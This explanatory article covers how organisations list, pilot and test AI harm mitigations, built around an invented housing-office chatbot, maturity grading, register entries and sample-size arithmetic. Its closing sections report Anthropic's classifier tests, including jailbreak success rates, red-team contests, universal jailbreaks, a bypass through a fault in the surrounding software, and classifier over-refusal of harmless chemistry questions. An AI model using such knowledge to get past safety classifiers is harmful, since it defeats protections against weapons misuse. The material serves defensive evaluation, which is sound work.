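# Mitigating harms from AI systems: from listed measures to piloted and tested ones, and monitoring for unexpected outcomes

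## What it means to list, pilot or test a mitigation

An organisation that deploys an AI system usually writes down how the system could hurt people and what it will do about each danger. These mitigations are technical and organisational measures that should make a harm rarer or less severe. Finding out whether a measure works takes more effort than listing it, and continues after release because some harms appear only once people depend on the system.

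In an invented example, a city housing office runs an assistant, built on a large language model, that answers tenants' questions on its website. A tenant asks how long she has to appeal against a refused application. The assistant says 30 days, but the limit is 14. She files on day 20 and loses her right to appeal. The office had foreseen this, and its remedy is that the assistant should never state a deadline itself. It should show the official deadlines page and offer to pass the question to staff.

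That remedy can exist in three quite different conditions. It may be a line in a risk document that nobody has built. It may be running in one branch office for six weeks, where staff notice that tenants do open the official page and that the queue of transferred questions is full by Monday noon. Or somebody may have put 1,000 past deadline questions to the assistant twice, without the rule and then with it, and counted 40 wrong deadlines the first time and 10 the second. (The 10 are questions that never use the word "deadline", so the rule misses them.)

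### The terms

A *harm* is damage to a person, group or organisation that the AI system causes or contributes to, such as the lost appeal. A *mitigation* is a technical or organisational measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. A mitigation is *listed* when someone has written it down but nobody has evidence yet that it works. It is *piloted* when it has run in real working conditions at limited scale. It is *tested* when someone has measured its effect on the harm against a comparison, in a way that could have shown it failing. A demonstration on five questions that the developers chose because the assistant handles them well is not a test, because it could hardly have failed.

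The *baseline* for comparison is the rate of harm without the mitigation or under the existing way of doing the work. In the example, it is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The office could also compare the assistant with its telephone desk, where staff sometimes misquote deadlines too. *Residual risk* is the harm still expected once the mitigations are in place. The remaining 1% error rate only approximates this harm, because some tenants will check the deadline before relying on it.

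The remaining terms belong to later steps of the work.

| Term | Meaning | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Running the system on live cases while nobody acts on its output | The assistant drafts answers to real questions, but tenants see only the staff's replies |
| Staged release | Opening a system to more users step by step, with conditions for each step | One branch first, then four, then the whole city |
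| Post-deployment monitoring | Measuring a system and its effects after it has entered at least partial working use | Staff check a sample of answers every week |
| Unexpected outcome | An effect of the system that was not on the list of harms before deployment | Tenants stop phoning, and the office no longer hears about broken heating |
| Drift | A change over time in the system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs | The city changes the appeal period from 14 days to 21 |
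| Trigger | A measured value, fixed in advance, at which a named person must take a stated action | At a set number of wrong deadlines in the weekly sample, the service manager switches the assistant off |
| Incident | An event in which the system caused harm or came close to doing so | A caseworker catches a wrong deadline a day before the tenant would have missed the real one |

### The Carnegie Mellon scale

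A *maturity matrix* is a table that grades an organisation's practice from worst to best, with a written criterion for each grade. The idea has been used in AI before. Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues set out 24 dimensions for Microsoft in *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (2023), after interviews and focus groups with over 90 specialists and practitioners. The CMMI Institute launched a separate model for governance teams in July 2026 (Salivio, 2026, *CMMI launches AI maturity model for governance teams*).

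*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, presents a matrix for grading mitigations partly by whether a team has only listed them or has piloted them. It is designed for assessors from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues call this kind of assessment "assurance", a word from accounting. An audit in their sense checks results, mostly after deployment, while assurance also examines how the organisation arrived at them and can start much earlier. The matrix's rows follow the life of a system from the first idea to monitoring, and the assessor grades each row as Lagging (1), Basic (2), Intermediate (3) or Industry-Leading (4). The matrix comes with a chart of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions for each role and a template for the final report.

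The "Impact Assessment" row in the testing stage covers who benefits from the system, who suffers from it and what the team has done about the harms.

| Grade | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Lagging | The team has not evaluated who benefits and who suffers | The benefits do not outweigh the harms |
| 2 Basic | The team has evaluated some of the impacts | Harms and benefits described in words, without a full analysis; some mitigations listed, but "not comprehensive or tested" |
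| 3 Intermediate | The team has evaluated the most consequential and likely impacts | Some comparison shows that benefits outweigh harms; some mitigations "listed and piloted" |
| 4 Industry-Leading | The team has evaluated all the potential impacts | A full, structured assessment shows that benefits outweigh harms; comprehensive and appropriate mitigations for any harms; monitoring plans to detect unexpected outcomes |

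The process half of a row covers how the team worked, and the outcome half covers what the work produced. Under the framework's *assurance report template*, the assessor fills in the process half from interviews and the outcome half from artifacts such as data, code, test results and documents. A housing office can easily score well on process and badly on outcome if its staff spent months working out with tenants' groups who could get hurt, but produced only a list of measures that nobody has built.

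Kim and colleagues grade both process and outcomes because they regard each as an incomplete signal of quality. They assume, as a widely accepted premise, that how an organisation designs and governs a system shapes how the system later behaves, and they do not try to show that good process causes good outcomes. The premise is plausible, but because they only assume it, a high process grade is no evidence that a particular mitigation works.

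### Why the grades are not one ladder

The word "tested" appears only once in the outcome column, at grade 2, where testing is described as missing. Grade 3 uses "piloted" instead, and grade 4 uses neither word. An office with a long, sensible list of measures and a monitoring plan could therefore meet grade 4's requirements for mitigations without having measured the effect of any of the measures.

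No grade in this row requires a test. The designers may have meant the grades to be cumulative, so that a 4 includes everything a 3 requires, but even then grade 4 would carry over only "piloted". The matrix is more explicit in its row on roll-back, the procedure for returning to an earlier version. There, grade 3 requires that the procedures exist and "have been tested", and grade 4 repeats the requirement.

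A better defence is that the testing stage has its own row on experimental design, and grade 3 of that row requires a structured real-world experiment with a sample size based on power calculations (estimates of how many cases it takes to detect an effect of a given size). This is a demanding requirement, but it applies to the AI system as a whole. The housing office could run such an experiment, find that the assistant answers tenants faster than the telephone desk and at least as accurately, and still not know whether the deadline rule has any effect.

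The rules for the final rating widen the gap. A row at grade 1 limits its stage to a rating of 2, and a row at grade 2 limits it to 3. If every row is at grade 3 or higher, the stage gets the top rating of 4, meaning "adequate compliance with best practices" and state-of-the-art industry standards. A rating of 1 means that the assessor had too little access to judge. The overall rating is that of the lowest-rated stage. An office that has piloted some of its mitigations but measured none can therefore get the top overall rating, provided its other rows also reach grade 3. The office may also not learn that there is more to do. Kim and colleagues want the assessor to recommend steps to the next grade wherever an organisation falls short of Industry-Leading, but their report template covers only moves from grade 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3.

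Rewording grade 4 would fix part of this, but not the order of the grades, because piloting and testing measure different things. A pilot shows whether a mitigation works in practice, such as whether tenants open the official page and whether staff can keep up with the transferred questions. A test shows how much the mitigation reduces the harm. Suppose the six-week pilot brings in 200 deadline questions and staff find 3 wrong answers. If the baseline error rate was 4%, the office would have expected 8 wrong answers, so 3 would suggest progress. If the baseline was 1.5%, it would have expected 3 anyway, which would suggest no improvement. The office cannot tell which is the case from the pilot alone.

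Medical researchers already distinguish piloting a treatment from testing it. In the extension of the *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting standard for randomised trials, to pilot studies, the main aim of a pilot is to learn whether a later, definitive trial can and should go ahead, and how. The definitive trial then measures whether the treatment works. The UK's National Institute for Health Research, in a definition quoted in *Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!*, likewise describes a pilot as a smaller version of the main study that checks whether its components work together. Published trials don't always use the term this way. *Pilot trials in physical activity journals*, a review, found that 55% of trials labelled as randomised pilots listed no objective about the feasibility of a later trial. A report that a mitigation was piloted is therefore hard to interpret without knowing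 what the pilot was meant to find out. AI pilots also differ from medical ones in that they tend to rehearse a release rather than a trial, and there may be no definitive trial afterwards to measure whether the mitigation works.

Amsterdam's welfare department piloted an algorithm called Smart Check, which used 15 data points to pick out applications for social assistance that might need investigation. An employee then checked those applications. The City of Amsterdam recorded in a public register that it had analysed the algorithm for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality, and that after the pilot it would decide whether the new way of working was better for citizens. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's account of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city found bias in testing and revised the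 algorithm, but some biases remained in the pilot, including against women. The city scrapped the system. The revision was a mitigation that seemed good enough to pilot but fell short in live use. The pilot could reveal this only because the city was still examining fairness while it ran.

It is therefore clearer to treat "piloted" and "tested" as separate properties. The deadline rule may have either without the other, and a pilot that includes a proper comparison can provide both.

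A pilot also exposes real people to the system, and a tenant who gets a wrong deadline during one loses her appeal just as she would after full deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, starts the post-deployment period when a system enters "at least partial working operation", which includes the six weeks at the branch office. The US federal reporting rules in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, instead treat "pilot" and "deployed" as separate statuses, and require answers about pre-deployment testing and ongoing monitoring only for fully deployed, high-impact uses.

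### How far the framework has been validated

Kim and colleagues tried their framework on two real systems. One tagged business documents in a large private firm, which had already decommissioned it. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency, and was still in testing. Two members of the research team did the assessments, interviewing 11 stakeholders for one to two hours each, four for the first system and seven for the second. The team separately interviewed six experts, three with a background in financial services, two in the car industry and one at a non-profit. The experts saw a presentation lasting about ten minutes and said what they expected of the framework.

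The interviews did reveal real problems. The document tool was built largely because of pressure from the business to show that it was doing something with AI, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end-user wanted concrete information about the tool's later effects and had no way to get it. Most of the experts found the framework sound and the split between process and outcome reasonable. This is more evidence than most such tools have. An earlier review by several of the same researchers found that about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

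The evidence for the grades themselves is still thin. The team used interviews about the first system to design the matrix and then applied the matrix to that same system, so only the housing tool came close to an independent test. A more serious weakness is that the researchers collected no outcome data, such as datasets, records of model performance or project documents. The outcome half of the matrix, which contains "listed" and "piloted", depends on these materials. The experts' approval doesn't make up for the missing data. Interviewers were to ask whether the grade descriptions were too strict or too lenient only if time allowed, and the sample rows for that question were organisational feasibility and model selection, not impact assessment.

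The researchers acknowledge most of this. They call their evidence exploratory and make no causal claims. They also note that both applications were retrospective and used existing systems, that they found their experts through their own contacts and referrals, and that they have yet to interview members of the affected communities. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells assurance services. The researchers think a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years that followed organisations as they acted on the recommendations and compared their systems with others. Even a good result would not show whether an office at grade 3 harms fewer tenants than one at grade 2, unless somebody also counted the harms at each grade.

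Three of the experts thought errors could arise from inconsistent judgments by assessors, among other causes. Both assessors came from the research team, so the study doesn't show how far two outsiders would agree on a grade. One expert found the framework too high-level, and another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI, the kind of model the housing office built its assistant on.

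## Writing a mitigation so that it can be tested

The matrix by Kim and colleagues also has a row for how specific an organisation's mitigations are, ranging from none, through "very broad" ones, to mitigations concrete enough to carry out without further specification. But a mitigation can be easy to carry out and still impossible to test. Staff could follow the instruction "Two caseworkers read the assistant's transcripts every Friday", but nobody could use it to work out whether tenants are any safer. For that, the entry also needs a number that the mitigation should change, and a value of that number that would count as failure.

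"Human oversight" and "user warnings" don't meet even the easier standard, because each can describe very different measures. Human oversight could mean a caseworker answering a tenant's question in place of the assistant or a manager reading a quarterly report about the assistant, but only the caseworker can keep a wrong answer from reaching the tenant. A user warning could be a line of grey text at the bottom of a page or a message the tenant has to confirm before going on.

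Published lists contain many such entries. A US Defense Department toolkit, hosted on the site Tradewind AI, lists "Designate individuals to monitor for emergent behavior" as a possible mitigation for new behaviours that emerge after deployment. An organisation could do this by adding a line to somebody's job description. For the disclosure of sensitive data, the toolkit has a line headed "Measurement" that contains only a plan to deploy privacy-monitoring software. Such entries are easier to excuse in a toolkit, where they are prompts for teams to work from, than in the register of an organisation whose system is already in public use.

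*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports, uses a coding rule that also works well on registers. A statement counts as substantive only if it describes both a specific way the risk arises and a concrete response to it. Under this rule, "we monitor" is not a mitigation, and "we have established AI governance" is boilerplate unless the company names something definite, such as mandatory audits. The rule is a minimum, because a promise with a specific target or date can also count as substantive, even if the company hasn't measured anything.

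### The register entry

The housing office's assistant answers 10,000 questions a week. Suppose 2% of the answers, or 200 a week, are wrong in a way that could cost a tenant a benefit. Most of these errors are about eligibility, which the deadline rule doesn't address. For example, a tenant asks whether she can claim a rent allowance while her adult son lives with her. The assistant says no because it has missed an exception for sons in full-time education. She believes it, so she doesn't apply and goes without the allowance until she learns otherwise.

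Safety engineers draw a sequence like this as a bow tie, with the dangerous event at the knot, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of AI agents, used the diagram to separate controls on causes from controls on consequences. In the housing office, the dangerous event is a tenant receiving a wrong answer. Passing the question to a caseworker is a control on causes, while backdating the claims of tenants whom the assistant misled is a control on consequences.

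The side matters because it determines what to count. The rate of wrong answers is a useful measure of whether the transfer to caseworkers works, but not of whether the backdating policy does, since that policy only reduces what a tenant loses from a wrong answer.

The office decides to send eligibility questions to caseworkers. Here is a poor register entry for that decision beside a testable one.

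| Field | Poor entry | Testable entry |
|---|---|---|
| How the harm comes about | Inaccurate information | The assistant wrongly tells a tenant that she does not qualify for a benefit. She believes it, does not apply and loses the money |
| Where the mitigation interrupts it | (blank) | Before the tenant sees any answer |
| Mitigation | Human oversight | Software recognises eligibility questions and passes them to a caseworker, who replies within one working day. The assistant gives no answer of its own |
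| Measure | Quality of answers | Share of all tenants' questions, transferred ones included, that get a reply that could cost the tenant a benefit. Caseworkers check a random sample against the benefit rules without seeing who wrote each reply |
| Baseline | (blank) | 2%, or 200 of 10,000 a week, for the assistant without the transfer |
| Pass mark | Acceptable accuracy | At most 1%, and 95% of transferred questions answered within one working day |
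| Owner | Project team | The service manager, who assigns caseworkers' hours and can switch the assistant off |
| Cost | (blank) | 150 caseworker hours a week, and a wait of up to a day for tenants |
| If it fails | Escalate as appropriate | The assistant goes offline, and its page shows the telephone number and the application forms, until a new version passes |

The words "transferred ones included" matter because caseworkers make mistakes too. If the office checked only the answers that the assistant still gives, every error that moved from the software to a caseworker would look like an error prevented, and anyone could bring the rate close to zero by transferring everything.

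The baseline has to be measured with the same method of checking and on the same mix of questions. A figure from the supplier's brochure won't do. The office's own figure from last spring won't do either if the supplier has replaced the underlying model since then, because the comparison would mix the effect of the new model with the effect of the transfer.

The pass mark is a matter of judgement and cannot be calculated. In its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), the UK government tells departments to decide how much risk they are willing to carry (their risk appetite) before they plan any treatment, ideally with sign-off from the board. It calls this the most challenging part of the exercise. Developers of the most capable models have the same difficulty, since there is no established way to validate their decisions about acceptable risk before release, according to the *International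 AI Safety Report 2026*. The housing office picks 1% because its telephone desk misinforms about one caller in a hundred, and it does not want to offer a worse service online. Someone could reasonably argue for a stricter mark, but the office should choose the mark before it sees the result.

The mitigation's owner needs the power to act on a bad result. A project manager whose success depends on the launch is a poor choice, and so is anyone who would have to ask another department for caseworkers.

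The fallback in the last field is to take the whole assistant offline. To block only eligibility questions, the office would need the recognition software to find them, and that software may be what failed. The UK government describes a clear response plan as "an important but often overlooked option", since a quick reaction can greatly reduce the damage.

### Checking the entry on paper

Some mitigations cannot reach their own pass mark, and arithmetic can show this before anybody builds them. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 weekly questions concern eligibility and that they account for 160 of the 200 harmful errors. The other 40 errors concern deadlines, documents and the like. The software recognises a share *r* of the eligibility questions, and caseworkers get 1% of their replies wrong. The expected number of harmful errors per week is then

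40 + 160(1 − *r*) + 20*r* = 200 − 140*r*

The first term stays at 40 because the transfer doesn't affect those questions. The second term is the errors in eligibility questions that the software misses. The third is the caseworkers' errors, which would total 20 if all 2,000 questions reached them.

If the software finds 90% of the eligibility questions, 74 errors remain and the measure passes. It fails if the software finds fewer than about 71%. Even perfect recognition would leave 60 errors, so this mitigation could not meet a pass mark of 0.5%, or 50 a week. An office that wanted 0.5% would need another measure for the other 40 errors.

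The formula assumes that the missed questions are no harder than the rest. They may well be harder, since an oddly phrased question can confuse both the recognition software and the assistant. If the assistant got missed questions wrong twice as often, the total at 90% recognition would rise from 74 to 90, which still passes.

The assumption about caseworkers is more fragile. At 90% recognition, they receive 1,800 questions a week. At five minutes each, that is the 150 hours in the register, or five people each spending 30 hours a week only on these questions. Every question the software transfers by mistake adds to the load. If the caseworkers hurry and their error rate rises from 1% to 5%, they make 90 harmful errors and the total reaches 146. The pass mark allows them an error rate of only about 2.4%. The mitigation therefore depends at least as much on whether the office can staff it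 as on the software, which the entry "human oversight" does not show.

Many registers use scores where this one uses counts. The UK government's toolkit has teams rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them, with a likelihood of 1 for probabilities under 5% and 5 for those over 80%. This is a sensible way to rank a long list of risks, but it can completely hide a mitigation's effect. If the event is a harmful error in one particular answer, the transfer cuts its probability from 2% to about 0.7%, but the likelihood score is 1 both times. If the event is that at least one tenant gets such an answer this week, it is almost certain with or without the transfer, so the score stays at 5. Unless the team also changes its impact score, the register will not show that the transfer removes 126 harmful errors a week.

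### The MIT catalogue

An office that needs ideas for mitigations can consult *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, a free public catalogue from the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In 2025 it held 831 entries from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and researchers. The initiative sorted nearly all of them into four categories (governance and oversight, technical and security measures, operational processes, and transparency and accountability) and 23 subcategories, such as staged deployment and incident reporting. It planned to expand the catalogue through a systematic review of more frameworks.

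The catalogue can help a team find kinds of mitigation it has not considered. A team that has thought only about preventing wrong answers will find appeal processes and remediation protocols under "User Rights & Recourse", and may get from there to the idea of backdating claims. The catalogue is less useful for finding a mitigation for one particular harm, because many entries do not name the risk they address. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) found that four of the 13 frameworks linked none of their mitigations to a risk, and two linked them only implicitly. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly report some mitigation but rarely connect it to a specific risk, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is adequate.

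A mitigation's inclusion in the catalogue is not evidence that it works. The team recorded an identifier, a name and a description for each mitigation, but no measured effect. They accepted only items that met their definition of a mitigation, "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". In practice, "reduces" has to mean "should reduce", because they drew the entries from documents that proposed mitigations, and a name and a description cannot show that a risk was reduced. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also instructs AI assistants that use its data to keep mitigation actions separate from evidence about effectiveness.

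Testing and auditing was the largest of the 23 subcategories in 2025, with 127 entries, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned in its first report on the catalogue that how often frameworks list a measure does not necessarily reflect its importance or adoption. The labels are also broad. "Risk management" covered both a formal method of hazard analysis and changes to the checks an organisation makes when it buys an AI system, and the initiative worried that organisations could do almost anything about risk and claim the label.

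*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) similarly notes that MIT's sister catalogue of risks does not show, or aim to show, how to measure any individual risk. The paper treats this as a trade-off for being comprehensive, which seems fair. A catalogue limited to mitigations with a measured effect would be far shorter, and less useful to someone looking for ideas.

Even an effect measured in one setting might not carry over to another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that how well a mitigation works may vary with the nature of the model. The housing office's tenants, benefit rules and caseworkers also differ from those elsewhere. If another city had halved its errors with the same kind of transfer, the office would have good reason to try it but would still need to test it.

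### What experts think works

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), one of the 13 frameworks behind the catalogue, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts which measures would be effective and technically feasible, and why. At least 91% of the experts considered every measure feasible. They rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information as the most effective, with 70% to 91% agreeing, depending on the type of risk.

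These percentages measure agreement among experts, not how much harm the measures prevent. About four in five of the experts came from universities and non-profit organisations and only 8% from industry, so probably few had run such measures inside a company. Calling a measure "effective" can also leave open how it would prevent harm. Incident reporting, the top-rated measure, happens after something has gone wrong, and it protects the next person only if somebody reads the report and changes something.

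Expert opinion is still the best evidence available for some questions. A larger study from the same team as *Unmitigated?* asked 272 experts about the probability and severity of 24 AI risks up to 2030. It was a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds. Saeri and colleagues justify relying on judgment there because many of these risks have not yet happened, so nobody can look up how often they occur. The housing office, by contrast, can count its harm, which happens about 200 times a week.

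### Choosing a mitigation, and what to test first

Workplace-safety specialists rank measures in what they call the hierarchy of controls. Removing the hazard comes first, then engineering that keeps people away from it, then procedures that staff must follow, and last of all warnings and protective equipment. The ranking reflects how much each measure depends on people doing the right thing every time. For the housing office it would look roughly like this:

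| Type | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Limit the assistant to repairs and opening hours, with fixed buttons instead of free text | Tenants lose most of the service and may ask a general chatbot instead |
| Engineer it out | Replace free-text eligibility answers with a calculator that applies the official rules | Someone must update the calculator whenever the rules change |
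| Procedure | A caseworker phones tenants whom the assistant has told they do not qualify | Depends on staff having time |
| Warning | A banner telling tenants that the assistant can be wrong | Tenants may ignore it |

The transfer to caseworkers is part engineering and part procedure, and it fails if either part does.

The hierarchy is a reasonable guide to where to look first, but a measure's position in it, like its inclusion in the MIT catalogue, doesn't show whether the measure works. Measures at the top can also remove what makes a system useful. In *The Perils of Agency*, developers of AI agents often had to reduce risk by limiting the features that made their products agents, such as autonomy and the use of tools. A housing office faces a milder version of the same choice, because removing free text would remove most of the reason for having a language model.

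The UK toolkit sorts the options differently, into avoiding, limiting, transferring and accepting a risk. Transferring a risk needs care, because a contract that makes the supplier liable for wrong answers may protect the office's budget, but the tenant has still lost her allowance. The register should keep showing 200 errors a week until someone has measured a lower number.

Offices can also combine measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that layers of flawed techniques can protect much better than any one of them. How much better is hard to predict from each measure's separate results. Suppose a banner on the assistant's answers persuades one misled tenant in four to check before acting. Of the 74 harmful errors that remain after the transfer, 18 are in caseworkers' replies, where no banner appears. The banner therefore leads tenants to check only a quarter of the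 other 56, which leaves 60 unchecked, rather than the 55 or so expected if it applied to all 74. Even more would go unchecked if tenants trusted the assistant more because they knew that a human handled the difficult questions.

With several candidates and limited time, the office should first test whatever could change its plans most for the least effort. The banner is easy to test, but it would meet the pass mark alone only if it made half of all misled tenants check, which seems unlikely given how readily people click past such banners. The transfer could achieve much more. Its most expensive part is the five caseworkers, and the office needs real staff and real questions to learn whether they stay accurate with a full queue. But it can test the recognition software in a few days by running it on last month's questions, without involving any tenants. If the software finds only 60% of the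 eligibility questions, the transfer would leave 116 harmful errors a week, and the office will have learned this before hiring anyone.

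## Testing a mitigation before release

The office's formula predicts that harmful errors will fall from 200 a week to 74 if the recognition software finds 90% of the eligibility questions, but nobody has checked the formula's assumptions. By testing the whole transfer, including the caseworkers, the office can count the wrong replies directly.

### The same questions, with and without the transfer

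The office draws a random sample of past questions, removes the tenants' names, and puts each question through the system twice, once with the transfer switched off and once with it on. Nothing else may differ between the runs, including the version of the supplier's model. Caseworkers who took no part in answering then check all the replies against the benefit rules, without knowing which run a reply came from. (They may guess from the tone, so it helps to strip out greetings and signatures.)

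The developers must not see the test questions in advance. If they adjusted the software after looking at its mistakes on last month's questions, its results on those questions no longer show how it handles new ones. Someone outside the project should set aside questions from another month and share them only when the software is final.

The office should also record the delays and extra work that unnecessary transfers cause. If the software wrongly transfers 5% of the 8,000 weekly questions unrelated to eligibility, 400 tenants will wait up to a day for answers to questions such as when the office opens, and the caseworkers' hours will rise from 150 to 183.

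Test results need to be reported both with and without the mitigation. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should report both, and most had reported only one. The result without safeguards shows how much damage a model could do if its safeguards failed, and the result with them shows whether they work. At the housing office, a broken transfer would mean 200 harmful errors a week again. Bowen and colleagues illustrated the point with four models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, but o1 answered at least 70% of a set of chemistry questions correctly and Gemini about 45%. A failure of o1's safeguards would therefore matter more, even though the two models looked equally safe with safeguards in place.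 GPT-4o scored about as high as o1 on the questions and complied with half the requests. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards and used the chemistry questions as a substitute, so the comparison is only a demonstration.

### How many answers are enough

The number of answers to check depends on how common the harm is and how large a drop the office wants to detect. For two separate samples of equal size, a standard approximation is

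*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of answers in each sample, or arm, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates without and with the mitigation. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 answers per arm.

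| Fall in the error rate | Answers per arm |
|---|---|
| 4% to 1% | 420 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 |

Testing both arms on the same questions can reduce the work, because only questions whose result changes help show whether the mitigation works. If the transfer corrects half of the errors and creates no new ones, about 790 questions, each answered twice, are enough. The office would then expect about eight changes, all improvements, and even six changes in the same direction would happen by chance only one time in 32. If the transfer corrects errors on 1.5% of the questions but creates new ones on another 0.5%, the office needs about 1,600 questions. Nobody knows this mix in advance, and a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so planning for 2,300 is safer.

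A test can show that errors fell without showing that they meet the pass mark of 1%. If the checkers find 23 errors in 2,300 replies, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 1.5%. Even if the true rate is 0.74%, as the formula in the register predicted, the office would need to check about 8,200 replies for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 1%. At three minutes a reply, that would take 410 hours. The office may reasonably accept weaker evidence, but it should decide this before the test and write the decision down.

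A test with no failures can also mislead. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a failure don't rule out an error rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly 100 harmful errors a week at this office. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out error rates above about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

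Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them to identify the most appropriate risk-management measures. They must test before the system goes on the market or into service, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. The housing office's measure is an example of such a metric, and its pass mark is an example of a threshold. Article 9 lets the provider choose the thresholds and the number of trials, and does not explicitly require a comparison with and without each measure. An assistant that only answers questions may not count as high-risk, but the category includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits.

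### Removing one mitigation at a time

An office that uses several mitigations needs to know how much each one adds to the others. The transfer and the banner illustrate this need. The banner leads one in four misled tenants to check the assistant's answer.

| Mitigations in use | Harmful errors a week that tenants don't catch |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Banner only | 150 |
| Transfer only | 74 |
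| Both | 60 |

On its own, the banner prevents harm to 50 tenants a week. If the office removes it from the full system, only 14 more tenants a week are harmed, because the transfer already handles most of the errors the banner would catch. The right figure for deciding whether to keep the banner while the transfer works is 14, but the banner prevents harm at the rate of 50 tenants a week when the transfer fails.

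Developers of the most capable models test the components of their mitigations both separately and together, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Separate tests help them find the weak component. Tests of the whole system can reveal failures that occur only when the components run together.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed tests of a mitigation meant to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude already refuses most such requests, but users can try to get around these refusals with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. The most worrying are *universal* jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field and so could let a non-expert get help throughout a long process.

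The mitigation consists of two classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise harmful content. One checks the user's request. The other rescores Claude's reply after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the reply off if the score gets too high. A "constitution" defines what to block by listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates example requests and replies for each kind, and the developers vary them by translating and paraphrasing, then train the classifiers on the results.

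Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude with and without its constitutional classifiers. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4% with the classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describes a held-out set of 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. This set may not have been fully separate from development, because the team also used its jailbreak dataset to choose how sensitive the classifiers should be. Still, the test had a baseline and could have shown that the classifiers didn't work.

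The researchers also measured two drawbacks of the classifiers. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations they raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant, but it may still be real, and an average doesn't show which users are affected most. Sharma and colleagues report a more noticeable increase in refusals for harmless questions about chemistry. A housing office could similarly find that wrongful transfers are rare overall but common among tenants who write in a second language.

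The team then measured what each layer of defence added, using a random tenth of the prompts from an earlier contest to break a prototype. A version of the model trained only to be helpful gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training reduced this to about 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Because the team added the layers in a fixed order, the output classifier could catch only what the input classifier had missed. Like the banner, it might have had a much larger effect on its own.

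Without classifiers, 14% of the prompts in this test worked on Claude, compared with 86% in the larger one. The difference comes mostly from the choice of prompts. For the larger test, the team kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. Contest participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, which probably made the answers less harmful. Neither percentage estimates how many real attempts would succeed, and the fall from 86% to 4.4% is hard to interpret without a description of the prompts tested.

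A fixed set of prompts also cannot show how well a defence withstands people who learn from failed attempts. In the contest, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. Testing only the classifier would have missed this fault. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week. The defence held for five days, and then four of the 339 participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. These participants had an easier task than real attackers because they got instant feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged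 throughout.

#### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that works in two stages. First, a probe that uses very little compute screens every conversation, based on the numbers Claude computes internally while it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the reply together. The final score combines the scores from both stages. The team paid people to attack this system and three earlier designs.

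| System | Computing cost (2025-style system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-style: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
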